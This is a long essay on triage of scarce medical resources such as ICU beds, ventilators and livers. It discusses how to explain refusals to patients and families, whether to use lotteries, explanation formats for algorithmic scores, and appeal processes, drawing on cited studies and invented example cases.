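> We had one bed, and you and another patient both needed it. We looked at people whose organs were failing about as badly as yours. Out of 100 people like that, we would expect 22 to live without a bed and 58 to live with one, so beds would save 36 of them. Out of 100 people like the other patient, beds would save 42, so we gave the bed to the other patient. These are estimates, and they are close. There is about a one in five chance that we ranked the two of you in the wrong order. We also can't tell which of the 100 people you would turn out to be.

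She should not tell him that the bed would not have helped, because it would have saved 36 people in 100. She also should not compare only 58 with 62, because the hospital's rule ranks people by how much they gain. "One in five" is the chance that the ranking is wrong about people like Karl and Judith, not the chance that Karl would have lived with the bed and Judith would have died.

If Karl dies without the bed, his family will probably ask whether it would have saved him. The honest answer is that there was about a 46% chance, though a hospital may dread telling them so. Out of 100 people like him, 78 would die without a bed, and 36 of those 78 would have lived with one. The chance that the bed would have saved him is therefore 36/78, not 58% or 36%.

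Patients may know very little about the allocation rule before they hear any figures. *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* (Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews with 36 people in the UK who were waiting for a kidney or had received one. Most knew that tissue matching mattered but were often unsure whether they understood the rest correctly. One man compared the system to the lottery. One woman had heard that there was no "top of the list", but had also been told that she was near the top.

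They also had their own views about what should count, giving an average of 8.3 out of ten to a patient's likelihood of dying without a transplant but only 6.5 to the gain in life expectancy. Someone with those priorities might assume from Karl's figures that the decision depended on how many patients live without a bed. The doctor therefore needs to explain the rule before she gives him any numbers.

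The interviewers did not ask anyone to interpret a probability, and everyone they spoke to was fluent in English. The study therefore can't show whether patients would understand the wording above. A hospital could test this by asking readers how many of the 100 people would live without a bed, and whether Karl would definitely have lived with one.

### Whether to toss a coin

Once Karl hears that there is a one in five chance of a mistake, he may ask why he didn't at least get a chance at the bed. If Judith gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.62 + 0.22 = 0.84. If Karl gets it, the number is 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78. A coin toss would give Karl a chance, but the expected number of survivors would be the average of the two, 0.81, which is 0.03 lower than if Judith always got the bed. Over 100 such pairs, three more people would die on average.

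John Taurek, who posed the lifeguard's problem, would toss a coin even between saving five swimmers and saving one, because none of the five stands to lose more than the one does and a coin gives all six the same chance. He was writing about numbers of people, but Karl could use the same reasoning, because he too stands to lose his life. Judith can reply that she would lose a bigger chance of living, which is the comparison a contractualist makes. That reply would be overwhelming if her gain were 60 points and his were 10. Since the gains are 42 and 36, it is still a reason to favor her, but Karl can fairly call it a slight one.

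The philosopher John Broome says a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain his view and apply it to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Broome thinks two people with equal claims to one kidney should have equal chances of getting it. It would be odd, then, if someone with a slightly weaker claim had no chance. A lottery gives everyone with a claim a "surrogate satisfaction", and Broome would give stronger claims better odds. If we measure claims by how much each patient would gain from the bed, Judith's chance of getting it would be 42/78, or 54%, and Karl's would be 46%. Compared with simply giving Judith the bed, this lottery would reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.028, almost as much as a coin toss would.

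Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery will sometimes let a trivial claim beat an overwhelming one. In a version that Jain and colleagues discuss, one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other has 1%, and the second patient wins once in 100 draws. They accept the objection and would meet the strongest claims without a lottery, holding one only among people near the cut-off.

They also argue that predictions are too uncertain to justify a strict ranking, and that the benefit lost by randomising may be "illusory". This seems only partly right. The six-point difference between Judith and Karl is the hospital's best estimate after allowing for errors in both directions, so uncertainty alone does not make a coin toss harmless. If the hospital could learn the true rates for people like Judith and people like Karl, it would save fewer than one extra person per 100 such pairs. Tossing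 a coin instead of following the estimate would save three fewer, so in this example it does more harm than the errors it is meant to guard against.

The argument is much stronger if the errors tend to go in one direction. If Karl is Black and the hospital uses an uncorrected SOFA score, his gain may well be higher than the estimate, and a coin toss might then save as many lives as following the estimate, or even more. Correcting the score would be better still, if the hospital has time.

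Jain and colleagues also propose a way of deciding who should enter the lottery. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed above the cut-off would get the resource. The rest would go by lottery, with better odds for people whom more models placed above it. They tried this on Swiss unemployment records, with the aim of helping people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, 32% of the places went by lottery, but the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising as many places among the people nearest the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%. In intensive care, a loss of 0.2 points could mean two more deaths for every 1,000 beds.

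In the Rochester simulation, a pure lottery also led to fewer additional deaths than one might expect. With one ventilator for every two patients, these are the extra lives each rule saved compared with drawing lots.

| Rule | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Maryland's plan | 9 |
| New York's plan | 13 |
| SOFA alone | 17 |
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29 |

Tossing a coin between nearly tied pairs like Judith and Karl would lead to 15 more deaths per 1,000 patients, about the same increase as replacing New York's rule with a pure lottery. New York's rule has such a small advantage over chance partly because it already uses lotteries within its tiers. Walsh and colleagues included a lottery among the eight strategies they simulated, but have not yet published the results.

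Lotteries also help when the same people would otherwise keep losing, as Hana might on the liver list. A patient who faced three coin tosses would have a one in eight chance of losing them all. Jain and colleagues found in simulations that giving up about 2% of the expected benefit could cut the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. This advantage matters less for ventilators, because someone who loses once rarely gets a second chance.

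Someone has to define a near-tie, which is difficult. Suppose the hospital holds a lottery between patients within five points of each other. Judith and Karl would enter a lottery if the hospital compared their chances with the bed (62 and 58), but not if it compared their gains (42 and 36). If three patients have gains of 42, 38 and 34, the second ties with both the first and the third, but the first and third do not tie. The hospital could avoid this inconsistency by measuring every gap from the highest-ranked patient. Someone who does not know the patients should make the draw and record it.

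A lottery also creates a new person who loses out. If Karl won the toss, the hospital would have to tell Judith that it expected her to gain more from the bed but tossed a coin anyway. Her complaint would be somewhat stronger than his is now. A hospital that has good reason to think its estimates are unbiased should probably give her the bed. It should toss a coin when about half of a set of equally accurate models rank each patient first, since it then has no real reason it could give either patient for choosing one over the other.

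### How strict ranking widens gaps between groups

A strict ranking can give one patient a bed and deny one to another who scored only a few points lower. If people with lung disease tend to score a little lower than others, many of them will miss out at once, and the problem gets worse as beds run short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows why this happens.

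Suppose 2,000 people need beds, with 1,000 in the top tier and 1,000 in the second. The hospital serves the top tier first and holds a lottery in whichever tier it can't serve completely. Of the 100 people with lung disease, only ten are in the top tier.

| Beds | People with lung disease who get one | Everyone else who gets one | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 55% | 76% | 21 points | 1.4 |
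| 1,000 | 10% | 52% | 42 points | 5.2 |
| 500 | 5% | 26% | 21 points | 5.2 |

With 500 beds instead of 1,500, the gap in percentage points is the same, but people without lung disease are more than five times as likely to get a bed as people with it, up from 1.4 times. An official who looked only at the percentage-point column might miss this change. Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to how people competing for help experience the shortage.

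Their own example uses data on homeless shelters in a large North American city. If families get housing before single adults, and there is only enough for 5% of people, then 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else get a place. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees are 26% more likely to get a place. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%.

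The hospital could do something similar by reserving 30% of its beds for the second tier. With 500 beds, this would lower the ratio from 5.2 to 1.5. Moon and Guha did not measure how such a change affects the total benefit. If the tiers accurately reflect who gains most from a bed, reserving beds for the second tier means more people die. If the score underestimates how much people with lung disease would benefit, some of those beds would go to patients who should have been in the top tier. The hospital therefore needs to check the score's calibration for people with lung disease before it can tell them whether the gap comes from saving more lives or from a mistake.

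## Writing the explanation and telling the person

A hospital that has checked its triage score and knows how far to trust it still has to explain the decision to the person who loses out. Suppose Lucia, who is 74, and Marek, who is 63, both need the last ventilator. Under their hospital's rule, staff add a patient's SOFA points for failing organs to two points for each full decade past age 50. The patient with the lower total is more likely to survive and gets the ventilator. The rule and the figures are invented.

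| Points for | Lucia | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 4 |
| Circulation | 1 | 3 |
| Kidneys | 3 | 0 |
| Age | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **9** |

Marek gets the ventilator. Lucia is too ill to talk, so a doctor has to explain this to her daughter.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

| Format | What Lucia's daughter would hear |
|---|---|
| Factor weights | Age added 4 points to your mother's score, her kidneys 3, her lungs 3 and her circulation 1. |
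| Counterfactual | If your mother had been under 60, she would have got the ventilator. |
| Similar case | Last winter we treated a woman of 76 whose lungs and kidneys were failing. She also scored 11, and she died on a ventilator. |
| General rule with her facts filled in | The ventilator goes to the patient with the lower score, who is more likely to survive. Your mother scored 11, with 7 points for her organs and 4 for her age. The other patient scored 9. |

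All four could be true, but the factor weights give a wrong idea of why Lucia lost. Age is at the top of the list, but Marek had points for age too. Lucia had two more points than he did for age and three more for her kidneys, so her kidneys were the main reason she didn't get the ventilator. Her lungs are listed as a factor against her, but they were in better shape than his. A factor's weight depends on whom the hospital compares her with, and her daughter wants to know how she compared with the patient who won.

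American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before hospitals used AI. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. By that standard, Lucia's daughter should be told that both her mother's kidneys and her mother's age affected the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives a practical argument for the same standard. Someone who learns only one of three reasons for losing a benefit may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. Lucia can't reapply, but if her daughter hears only about the kidneys, she could waste an hour disputing a kidney grade of 3 that should have been 2, when even with the correct grade her mother would have lost by 10 points to 9.

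*Comparables XAI* (2026) notes that lay people find examples of similar cases intuitive, and proposes making them more faithful by tracing how the prediction changes between the example and the person. But a hospital can usually find a similar patient who died and another who lived, and either will sound like proof. Lucia's daughter can also object that her mother is not the patient in the example.

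Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran an early comparison of explanation formats. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer made a decision against someone, such as refusing them a loan or a promotion or freezing their bank account. They tested factor weights, counterfactuals (which they called sensitivity), similar cases, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. They did not test a general rule with the person's facts filled in.

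In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, seeing either one format of explanation throughout or none. The format made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. It mattered more in another experiment, where 65 people saw four lenders or insurers refuse the same applicant, each with a different kind of explanation. Explanations that cited similar cases were rated worst, most consistently when compared with counterfactuals. With these explanations, people thought the process was less fair and the factors less appropriate, and in the loan cases they thought the refusal was less deserved.

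Lucia's daughter will hear one explanation, not four, so the first experiment is closer to her situation. It suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect much from changing the format alone. Interviews with 19 other people may explain why counterfactuals did relatively well. One participant accepted a refused loan partly because they were told that £2,000 more income would have been enough. Others thought it unfair to judge people by things outside their control, and one pointed out that "you don't choose your gender". If people like counterfactuals because they offer a way forward, the advantage may disappear when the counterfactual is about being 59.

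Newer studies haven't settled this. Trapp and Sadeghi (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, tested explanations of smart-home systems on 17 people, who preferred plain causal explanations when short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. That fits the guess about age, but dealing with a faulty heating rule is very different from being refused a ventilator. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* used language models in place of human readers. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared these formats among people who were refused scarce treatment.

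For now, the general rule with the facts filled in looks like the best choice. It is the only one of the four that gives the hospital's aim, and so the only one that offers a justification as well as an explanation. It is honest only if the hospital followed the rule. If the rule has 22 inputs, the full explanation becomes unreadable, so the doctor should mention the few inputs that separated the two patients and hand over a sheet with the rest.

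### When there is nothing to change

Computer scientists developed counterfactual explanations largely with loans in mind. "You would have got the loan if you earned $5,000 more" tells an applicant what to do next. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse and distinguish it from contesting a decision that has already gone wrong. They point out that it doesn't help a job applicant to hear that he would have got an interview if he were three years younger. Telling Lucia's daughter that her mother needed to be under 60, or to have working kidneys, would be no more helpful and much crueller.

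The advice implied by a counterfactual explanation can be harmful even when a patient has time to follow it. On a liver waiting list that puts the sickest first, the quickest way to get a transplant is to become sicker, so a counterfactual would in effect advise the patient to become sicker.

The cut-off also moves. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) explains that when only k people can get something, the score they need is the kth highest, which depends on everybody else. Suppose three livers are available and the top four patients score 90, 84, 80 and 77. The hospital tells the fourth patient that 81 would be enough. She reaches 81, but a new patient has arrived with 88, and the third-highest score is now 84. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes an applicant with much the same problem. Advice can also fail because everyone who follows it pushes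 the cut-off up, while the number of livers stays the same. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found that setting each person a separate target could make the advice more reliable, but people would have to do more to follow it.

Patients may also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, which is about as long as people wait for some organs.

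Some software avoids useless advice by never changing facts such as age. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a credit example in which the user tells the program to hold age fixed. This is sensible for a loan, but for Lucia the same setting would produce a sentence about her kidneys and omit her age, which added the most points.

An "even if" explanation suits unchangeable facts better. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) showed people feedback for imaginary bank customers, including a 57-year-old woman who would have been refused even a much smaller loan because of her age. Lucia's doctor could say that even if her blood pressure had been normal, she would still have come second because of her age and kidneys. This is true (her total would have been 10), and it could matter a great deal to a daughter who blames herself for noticing the low blood pressure a day late.

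Counterfactuals can still expose a wrong entry. Suppose the doctor says that Lucia would have got the ventilator if her kidneys had been working normally. Her daughter remembers that a blood test last week was normal, and a nurse discovers that the result on file belongs to another patient. The sentence about being under 60 was just as true but would have left the mistake hidden. Huang and Grote make this point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly. They conclude that the bank should simply show her the record, which they say guarantees that any error will come to light. A hospital can't rely on that guarantee, because Lucia's daughter can confirm her mother's age and past illnesses but not her oxygen level an hour ago. Staff have to recheck the measurements themselves, ideally before they rank any patients.

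Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also treat wrong data as a good reason to overturn a decision, if the correct data would have reversed it. They give less weight to counterfactuals as evidence that the model itself is wrong. If a tiny change would have reversed a decision, the model would treat two nearly identical people differently. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this proves at most that the model is wrong about one of them, who may not be the person complaining. In triage it doesn't prove even that, because when two nearly identical patients need the same ventilator, one of them has to go without.

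Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. One counterfactual can't rule out discrimination, because a model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With three forbidden characteristics there are seven combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions needs a limit, because repeated queries can leak private information. This questioning could work well for someone waiting for a liver, but in Lucia's case it could only help her family afterwards.

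### What to say about the patient who won

Any useful explanation to Lucia's daughter reveals something about Marek. The counterfactual does too, because telling her that any score below 9 would have been enough discloses his score.

Some doctors would rather not mention the other patient. In *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* (Cooper, Joglekar and colleagues, 2005), a trainee in a Toronto intensive care unit said that telling someone they were "low priority as compared to another patient" seemed "kind of wrong". The phrase "low priority" is wrong for a bedside. But leaving out the comparison makes it sound as if the hospital had judged Lucia not worth treating, when it would have ventilated her if it had had a second machine. The doctors in the same study expected this comparison for themselves. One said that when a bed went to somebody else, he would usually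 ask why and get some sort of rationale.

Lucia's daughter should therefore hear that there was another patient and what that patient's total was, but not the patient's age, sex or diagnosis. In a small hospital, she may recognize "a man of 63 with good kidneys" in the next room a week later and blame him, though he did nothing wrong.

A mistake in Marek's record matters as much as one in Lucia's, but Lucia's daughter can't check his. If his kidneys should have scored 3 instead of 0, his total would be 12 and Lucia should have had the ventilator. Somebody who didn't make the decision should therefore check both records, and the doctor should be able to tell the daughter that this has happened.

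### The SHARE script

Cooper and colleagues interviewed 18 staff of the Toronto hospital in 2003, when its 18-bed unit was usually full. Most of the critical care physicians saw no need to tell the families of patients they had turned down if other doctors were looking after those patients. Some trainees did talk to families, but only about patients they thought unsuitable for intensive care. Referring doctors usually had to tell the families, but they complained of vague answers and sometimes got the news through a receptionist at the operating room desk. Nurses also gave out beds unofficially, so a doctor talking to a family might not know who had made the decision or why. Nothing in the study suggests bad intentions, but telling families was not part of anyone's job. The study covered one hospital on ordinary busy days, and the researchers interviewed only three critical care physicians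 and no patients or relatives.

In 2020, VitalTalk, a nonprofit that trains clinicians to talk about serious illness, published a script for this conversation in its *COVID Ready Communication Playbook*. The script, called SHARE, is only for hospitals that have declared a crisis.

The doctor first shows the guideline, starting with the part that applies to this patient. This makes clear that the rule existed before Lucia arrived, but it works only if the hospital has a guideline that a layperson can read.

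She then gives the *headline*, which is what the guideline means for this patient's care. VitalTalk advises saying what the team will do before what it won't. In its sample wording, the clinician promises to "do everything we can" on an ordinary ward, then rules out intensive care and resuscitation. This order is kind, but a frightened listener may hear "everything" and miss the rest. The promise is also not quite true, because "everything" would include a ventilator. It would be safer to tell Lucia's daughter first what the team won't do, and straight afterwards what it will.

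Next the doctor *affirms the care* that the patient will get. *Integrating palliative care with intensive care for critically ill patients* reports that families are more satisfied when clinicians assure them that the patient will not be abandoned and will not suffer. *Mastering your fellowship* (Naidoo, von Pressentin and colleagues, 2020), a set of model exam answers for South African family doctors, warns against ever saying that nothing more can be done. SHARE's wording also includes "we hope you will recover", which a doctor should leave out if she doesn't expect the patient to recover.

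*Responding to emotion* comes fourth in the script, but in practice it may have to come after the first sentence. Strong feelings make it hard to take in information, so if the doctor goes straight on to the scoring rule, the family probably won't follow it. Naidoo and colleagues recommend asking what the family already knows, giving information in small pieces and using silence. The German health workers in *Inpatient generalist palliative care during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* said that staff need to leave longer pauses on the telephone and put their sympathy into words, because the family can't see their faces.

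Finally, the doctor *emphasises that the same rules apply to everyone*. This answers the suspicion that Marek had friends on the board, but not an objection to the rule itself, since a hospital could apply a bad rule to everyone.

VitalTalk suggests replies for doctors facing angry questions. If a relative asks whether staff are discriminating against a woman because she is old, the doctor is to say no and explain that people in the community developed the guidelines. But Lucia's age added four points to her score, and if her daughter were given that reply and later learned about the points, she would be right to feel deceived. An honest doctor would say that age does count and explain why the hospital thinks it should. VitalTalk says its tips steer away from complex discussions of rationing, which is reasonable for the first five minutes but doesn't justify a misleading answer to a direct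 question.

The version in Cleveland Clinic's *S.H.A.R.E* changes the reason. In its sample wording, neither intensive care nor resuscitation "is likely to get you better". That may be true of some patients, but if the real reason is that somebody else needed the ventilator, it is false and denies the family the one fact that would let them question the decision.

In *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge*, Anantham, Chai-Lim and colleagues (2020) recommend SHARE to hospitals in Singapore and say doctors should not encourage an "illusion of choice". It would be unkind to ask Lucia's daughter what she wants done with the ventilator when the team has already given it to Marek. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether the script helps families or improves their understanding of the decision. SHARE is a good guide to how doctors should speak to families,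 but the facts behind the score, the uncertainty and the way to challenge the decision have to come from elsewhere.

### Who should speak

Lucia's own doctor knows her and will still be there tomorrow, but under many plans that doctor does not make the triage decision. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy (2021) excludes the clinicians treating a patient from triage decisions, to make the decisions more objective and spare the clinicians distress. A separate triage team decides, then works with the attending physician to tell the family. AHMC Health (2021) likewise has the triage officer and the attending physician work out together how to tell the family. Anantham and colleagues propose that experienced medical social workers lead the conversations, because frontline doctors may not have time.

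The triage officer can explain why Lucia lost out, which her doctor may not be able to do. But he is a stranger who may never have seen Lucia, and he leaves after giving the reasons. If her doctor speaks alone, the doctor may have no explanation and just blame the committee. It seems best for the doctor to break the news with the triage officer there or on the phone. Afterwards, the family needs one person to go to. *Making Family-Centered Care for Adults in the ICU a Reality* recommends naming someone whose word counts as official when staff say different things.

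A machine could deliver the message at any hour, in any language and without impatience. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports research in which giving reasons narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. But that research concerns who makes the decision, and who delivers it matters for other reasons. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed found automated decisions impersonal, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". A program also can't recheck Lucia's blood pressure or sit with her daughter. It could reasonably draft the sheet of facts and answer questions about it later, if staff have checked what it writes.

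When a person speaks, the software may still affect what she says. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care, saw an estimate from what they believed was one of two AI systems, and then estimated again. Both systems gave the same numbers, but one also displayed a chart of the factors behind them. The researchers measured how far the physicians moved towards the advice:

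weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

A physician who started at 40%, saw advice of 70% and moved to 50% would score 0.33. The median score was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases, the physicians didn't change their estimates.

Months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. The median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with the chart and 4 for the one without (p = 0.007), even though the researchers had generated the chart's values at random and some of its factors were fictional. The chart hadn't visibly changed the physicians' estimates, and some had questioned parts of it at the time. The later ratings came only from physicians who remembered the systems.

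The study didn't include families, but a doctor who has seen a convincing chart might well speak to Lucia's daughter with more confidence than the evidence justifies, and might give her the chart's factors as reasons. A hospital should check that the factors in a chart produced the score before showing the chart to its doctors.

### Accounts given after a rescue

After an earthquake, nobody can explain the ranking to the people under the rubble, and they and their families often don't know there is one. Lucia's daughter at least knows that the hospital refused her mother something, but a man whose brother died in a collapsed building may never learn that a crew considered that building and went elsewhere. The rescue service therefore has to approach him, and it can tell him the truth only if it recorded the decision at the time.

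Suppose a crew has to choose between two buildings at 14:10. The crew can hear tapping from a shop, where software estimates that three people are alive and that reaching them will take two hours. The crew has heard nothing from a block of flats, where the software estimates that two of the ten missing residents are alive, and digging would take four hours. The crew goes to the shop and saves three people. Five residents of the flats, including the brother, turn out to have survived until the evening.

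The crew's choice was sensible given what it knew, but five deaths make it look terrible. Without a record, the crew members will disagree about what they heard and when, and a report written a month later will probably make the decision look either more careful or more careless than it was. The record should include the time, the options, the information about each one, the software's version and estimates, and whether the crew followed the software's advice. It should also list what nobody had checked, because the family ought to know if, for example, a listening device sat unused in the truck.

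Staff should add later discoveries without changing the original entries. The brother's family needs to hear both that the estimate was two survivors and that there were actually five. Telling them only the estimate would be accurate but would hide that it was wrong, and leaving it out would make it sound as if the crew had known there were five.

*When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes software that Kitware built with this sort of scrutiny in mind for In the Moment, a battlefield triage programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The software uses large language models to assess each course of action against set values, then recommends one and gives reasoning that a person can challenge. Kitware also says that organisations need audit trails to examine a recommendation afterwards. This is the developer's own account, and its tests used simulated patients.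 The model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice, so the audit trail should also keep everything the model received. Investigators could then run the one-detail test on that choice.

### The same message, written badly and well

Lucia's doctor has a minute or two with her daughter. She could say this:

> I'm sorry, but our AI triage system has found that your mother isn't a suitable candidate for a ventilator. At her age it wouldn't have helped. If her kidneys had been stronger, the result might have been different. We assess everyone in the same way. I'm afraid there's nothing more we can do.

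| Words | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|
| "our AI triage system has found" | People chose the rule and people applied it. This leaves the daughter with nobody to question. |
| "isn't a suitable candidate" | Lucia was suitable. She would have had a ventilator if there had been two. |
| "it wouldn't have helped" | The hospital doesn't know this, and its score doesn't show it. |
| "If her kidneys had been stronger" | She can't act on this, and without the result or its date she can't check it either. |
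| "we assess everyone in the same way" | This is true, but the doctor hasn't said what the way is. |
| "nothing more we can do" | The team can still treat her breathlessness and stay with her. |

Or she could say this:

> I have very bad news. Your mother needs a ventilator, and we can't give her one. We had one left, and two patients needed it. The hospital's rule gives it to the patient who is more likely to survive, going by a score where lower is better. The other patient scored 9 and your mother scored 11. Seven of her points are for her lungs, kidneys and circulation. Four are for her age, because older people with this illness die more often. The score is an estimate, and a ventilator might have saved her. This sheet lists the facts we used. Her kidney result is from six this morning. If anything looks wrong to you, we'll check it now, because another ventilator may come free. We'll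 keep giving her oxygen and treat her breathlessness, and you can stay with her. I'm here until eight. Dr Novak, who applied the rule, is here too and can tell you how to challenge the decision.

| Words | Why they are there |
|---|---|
| "we can't give her one" | The refusal comes early and in plain words. The doctor doesn't ask for a decision that the daughter can't make. |
| "two patients needed it" | The daughter learns that her mother lost to somebody, but nothing that would identify him. |
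| "more likely to survive" | This is the hospital's aim, which she may reject. |
| "Four are for her age" | She would probably have asked. Hearing it now is better than finding it on the sheet. |
| "a ventilator might have saved her" | This is painful, and leaving it out would make the decision sound more certain than it was. |
| "from six this morning" | A date and time give her something to compare with what she remembers. |
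| "I'm here until eight" | A promise with a time in it is easier to believe than a promise to do everything. |
| "Dr Novak applied the rule" | A named person answers for the decision. |

The better message takes a little over a minute to say aloud, which is still too long to say without stopping. The doctor should wait after "two patients needed it", because Lucia's daughter may not take in anything else that day. She can read the sheet when she wants to know why.

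## Appeals, corrections and legal rights

Dr Novak can tell Lucia's daughter how to challenge the decision, but the route depends on what the daughter thinks went wrong. The hospital may have had a fact wrong or misapplied its rule. The rule itself may be a poor fit for her mother's case or bad in general. Lucia lost by 11 points to 9, and any of these problems could have changed the result.

| Objection | Example | If she is right | Time needed to hear it |
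|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The kidney result belongs to another patient, and Lucia's kidneys are normal. | Her total falls to 8, and she comes first. | Minutes, if staff can find the right result or repeat the test at the bedside |
| A misuse of the rule | The rule applies only when no hospital in the region has a free ventilator, and one does. | Lucia can have that ventilator. | Minutes, by telephone |
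| An exception | Her kidneys have worked badly for 20 years, which may say little about whether she will survive this illness. | Without those 3 points, her total is 8. | Hours or days, because doctors have to weigh the evidence |
| The rule itself | Age should not count. | Both patients have 7 points, so they tie. | Months or years, at a policy review |

A hospital can't leave its last ventilator idle while it hears an appeal, because Marek could die in the meantime. In a surge, it can usually hear only the first two objections in time to help Lucia. Doctors on call could consider an exception for a patient who can manage on oxygen for a few hours. An objection to the rule itself will come too late for her, but the hospital should still record it and pass it to the people who review the rule. Dr Novak applied the rule, so somebody else should hear the appeal.

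### When a successful appeal costs somebody else

If Lucia's daughter wins her appeal, Marek loses a ventilator he would otherwise have had, and his family had no part in the argument. Some people conclude that triage should not allow appeals, because each successful appeal only moves the loss to another person.

This objection is weak when the appeal corrects a mistake. If Lucia's true total was 8, Marek came first only because of another patient's blood test. The hospital can give him the reason it would have given without the error, that Lucia was more likely to survive. Refusing appeals wouldn't protect people like Marek in general, since the next mistake could just as easily count against them.

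Exceptions are harder to defend, because Marek came first under the published rule. If the hospital ignores Lucia's old kidney disease, it should check whether some of Marek's 4 lung points also come from an old condition. Otherwise, patients with confident relatives will win more often.

Suppose staff discover the kidney error after Marek is on the ventilator, and the rule forbids taking it away. By the time another ventilator comes free, a new patient has arrived with 7 points. The hospital wronged Lucia and may want to put her first to make up for it. That would deny the new patient the ventilator because of a mistake he had nothing to do with, although he has the better chance of surviving. It seems fairer to rank Lucia by her correct score of 8, even though she would lose again, and to offer her family an apology and compensation.

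### Liver appeals in Britain and the United States

The UK has had a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants since January 2011. It decides whether someone who falls outside the standard criteria may join the waiting list. Patients who join on appeal wait under the same allocation rules as everyone else, so approval itself gives them no extra priority.

A transplant centre submits the appeal on a standard form. The other six UK centres each have a vote, and the appeal succeeds if four vote in favour. The voters consider whether the patient has a better than 50% chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. They also consider whether the patient has a more than 9% chance of dying within a year without one, or a poor quality of life that a new liver should improve. Centres have 12 hours to respond in super-urgent cases, where the patient could die within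 days. Other decisions take up to five working days.

Results published in January 2026 cover the panel's first ten years.

| Appeals, 2011 to 2020 | Received | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, other | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| **All** | **149** | **128 (86%)** |

Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a liver. Ten of the other 23 became too ill for a transplant after joining the list, and two died waiting. Among the transplant recipients, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for routine first transplants are about 95% and 83%, but the appeal patients had a median age of only 39, which may explain some of the difference.

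The panel evidently admits patients who do well, but it is harder to tell whether it turns away the right people, because none of the 19 adults it declined went on to have a transplant. The high approval rate probably also reflects which cases doctors send. Fifteen appeals a year is not many, and the figures leave out patients whose centres decide not to appeal.

Sarah Meredith couldn't have used this panel to question how the Transplant Benefit Score ranked her, because that was a dispute about priority. The appeals process that the 2025 review recommended would cover such disputes. PSC Support wanted the process to start immediately and be open to everyone, and reported that patients were anxious and frustrated that they couldn't query their position. It also argued that appeals could work only if patients could see and understand their scores. That seems right, since a patient who doesn't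 know her score can't tell whether it is wrong.

American transplant programmes can already appeal decisions about a patient's priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant rules, describes the process in *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. A programme can ask the board for an exception when the standard score does not reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver. Liver doctors and surgeons from around the country review the request. If they refuse it, the programme can appeal to nine randomly chosen board members, who discuss the case by telephone.

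These exceptions displace other people more directly than the British ones, because a higher score moves one patient past others who are already waiting. In both countries, doctors may have to judge the case of a patient who competes with their own patients. The British approval rate suggests that this competition doesn't lead to many refusals there. Choosing reviewers at random from a national pool also makes it harder for a few neighbouring hospitals to trade favours.

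If a board keeps granting the same exception, the rule probably needs to change. The British panel repeatedly approved patients who had certain metabolic diseases, including acute intermittent porphyria, or some complications of earlier transplants. Adding these conditions to the standard criteria would also help patients whose doctors never thought of appealing.

### Giving back lost waiting time

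Sometimes a rule treats thousands of people wrongly before anyone changes it. American kidney patients gain transplant priority largely by waiting, and those not on dialysis start gaining waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an equation published in 1999 raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients.

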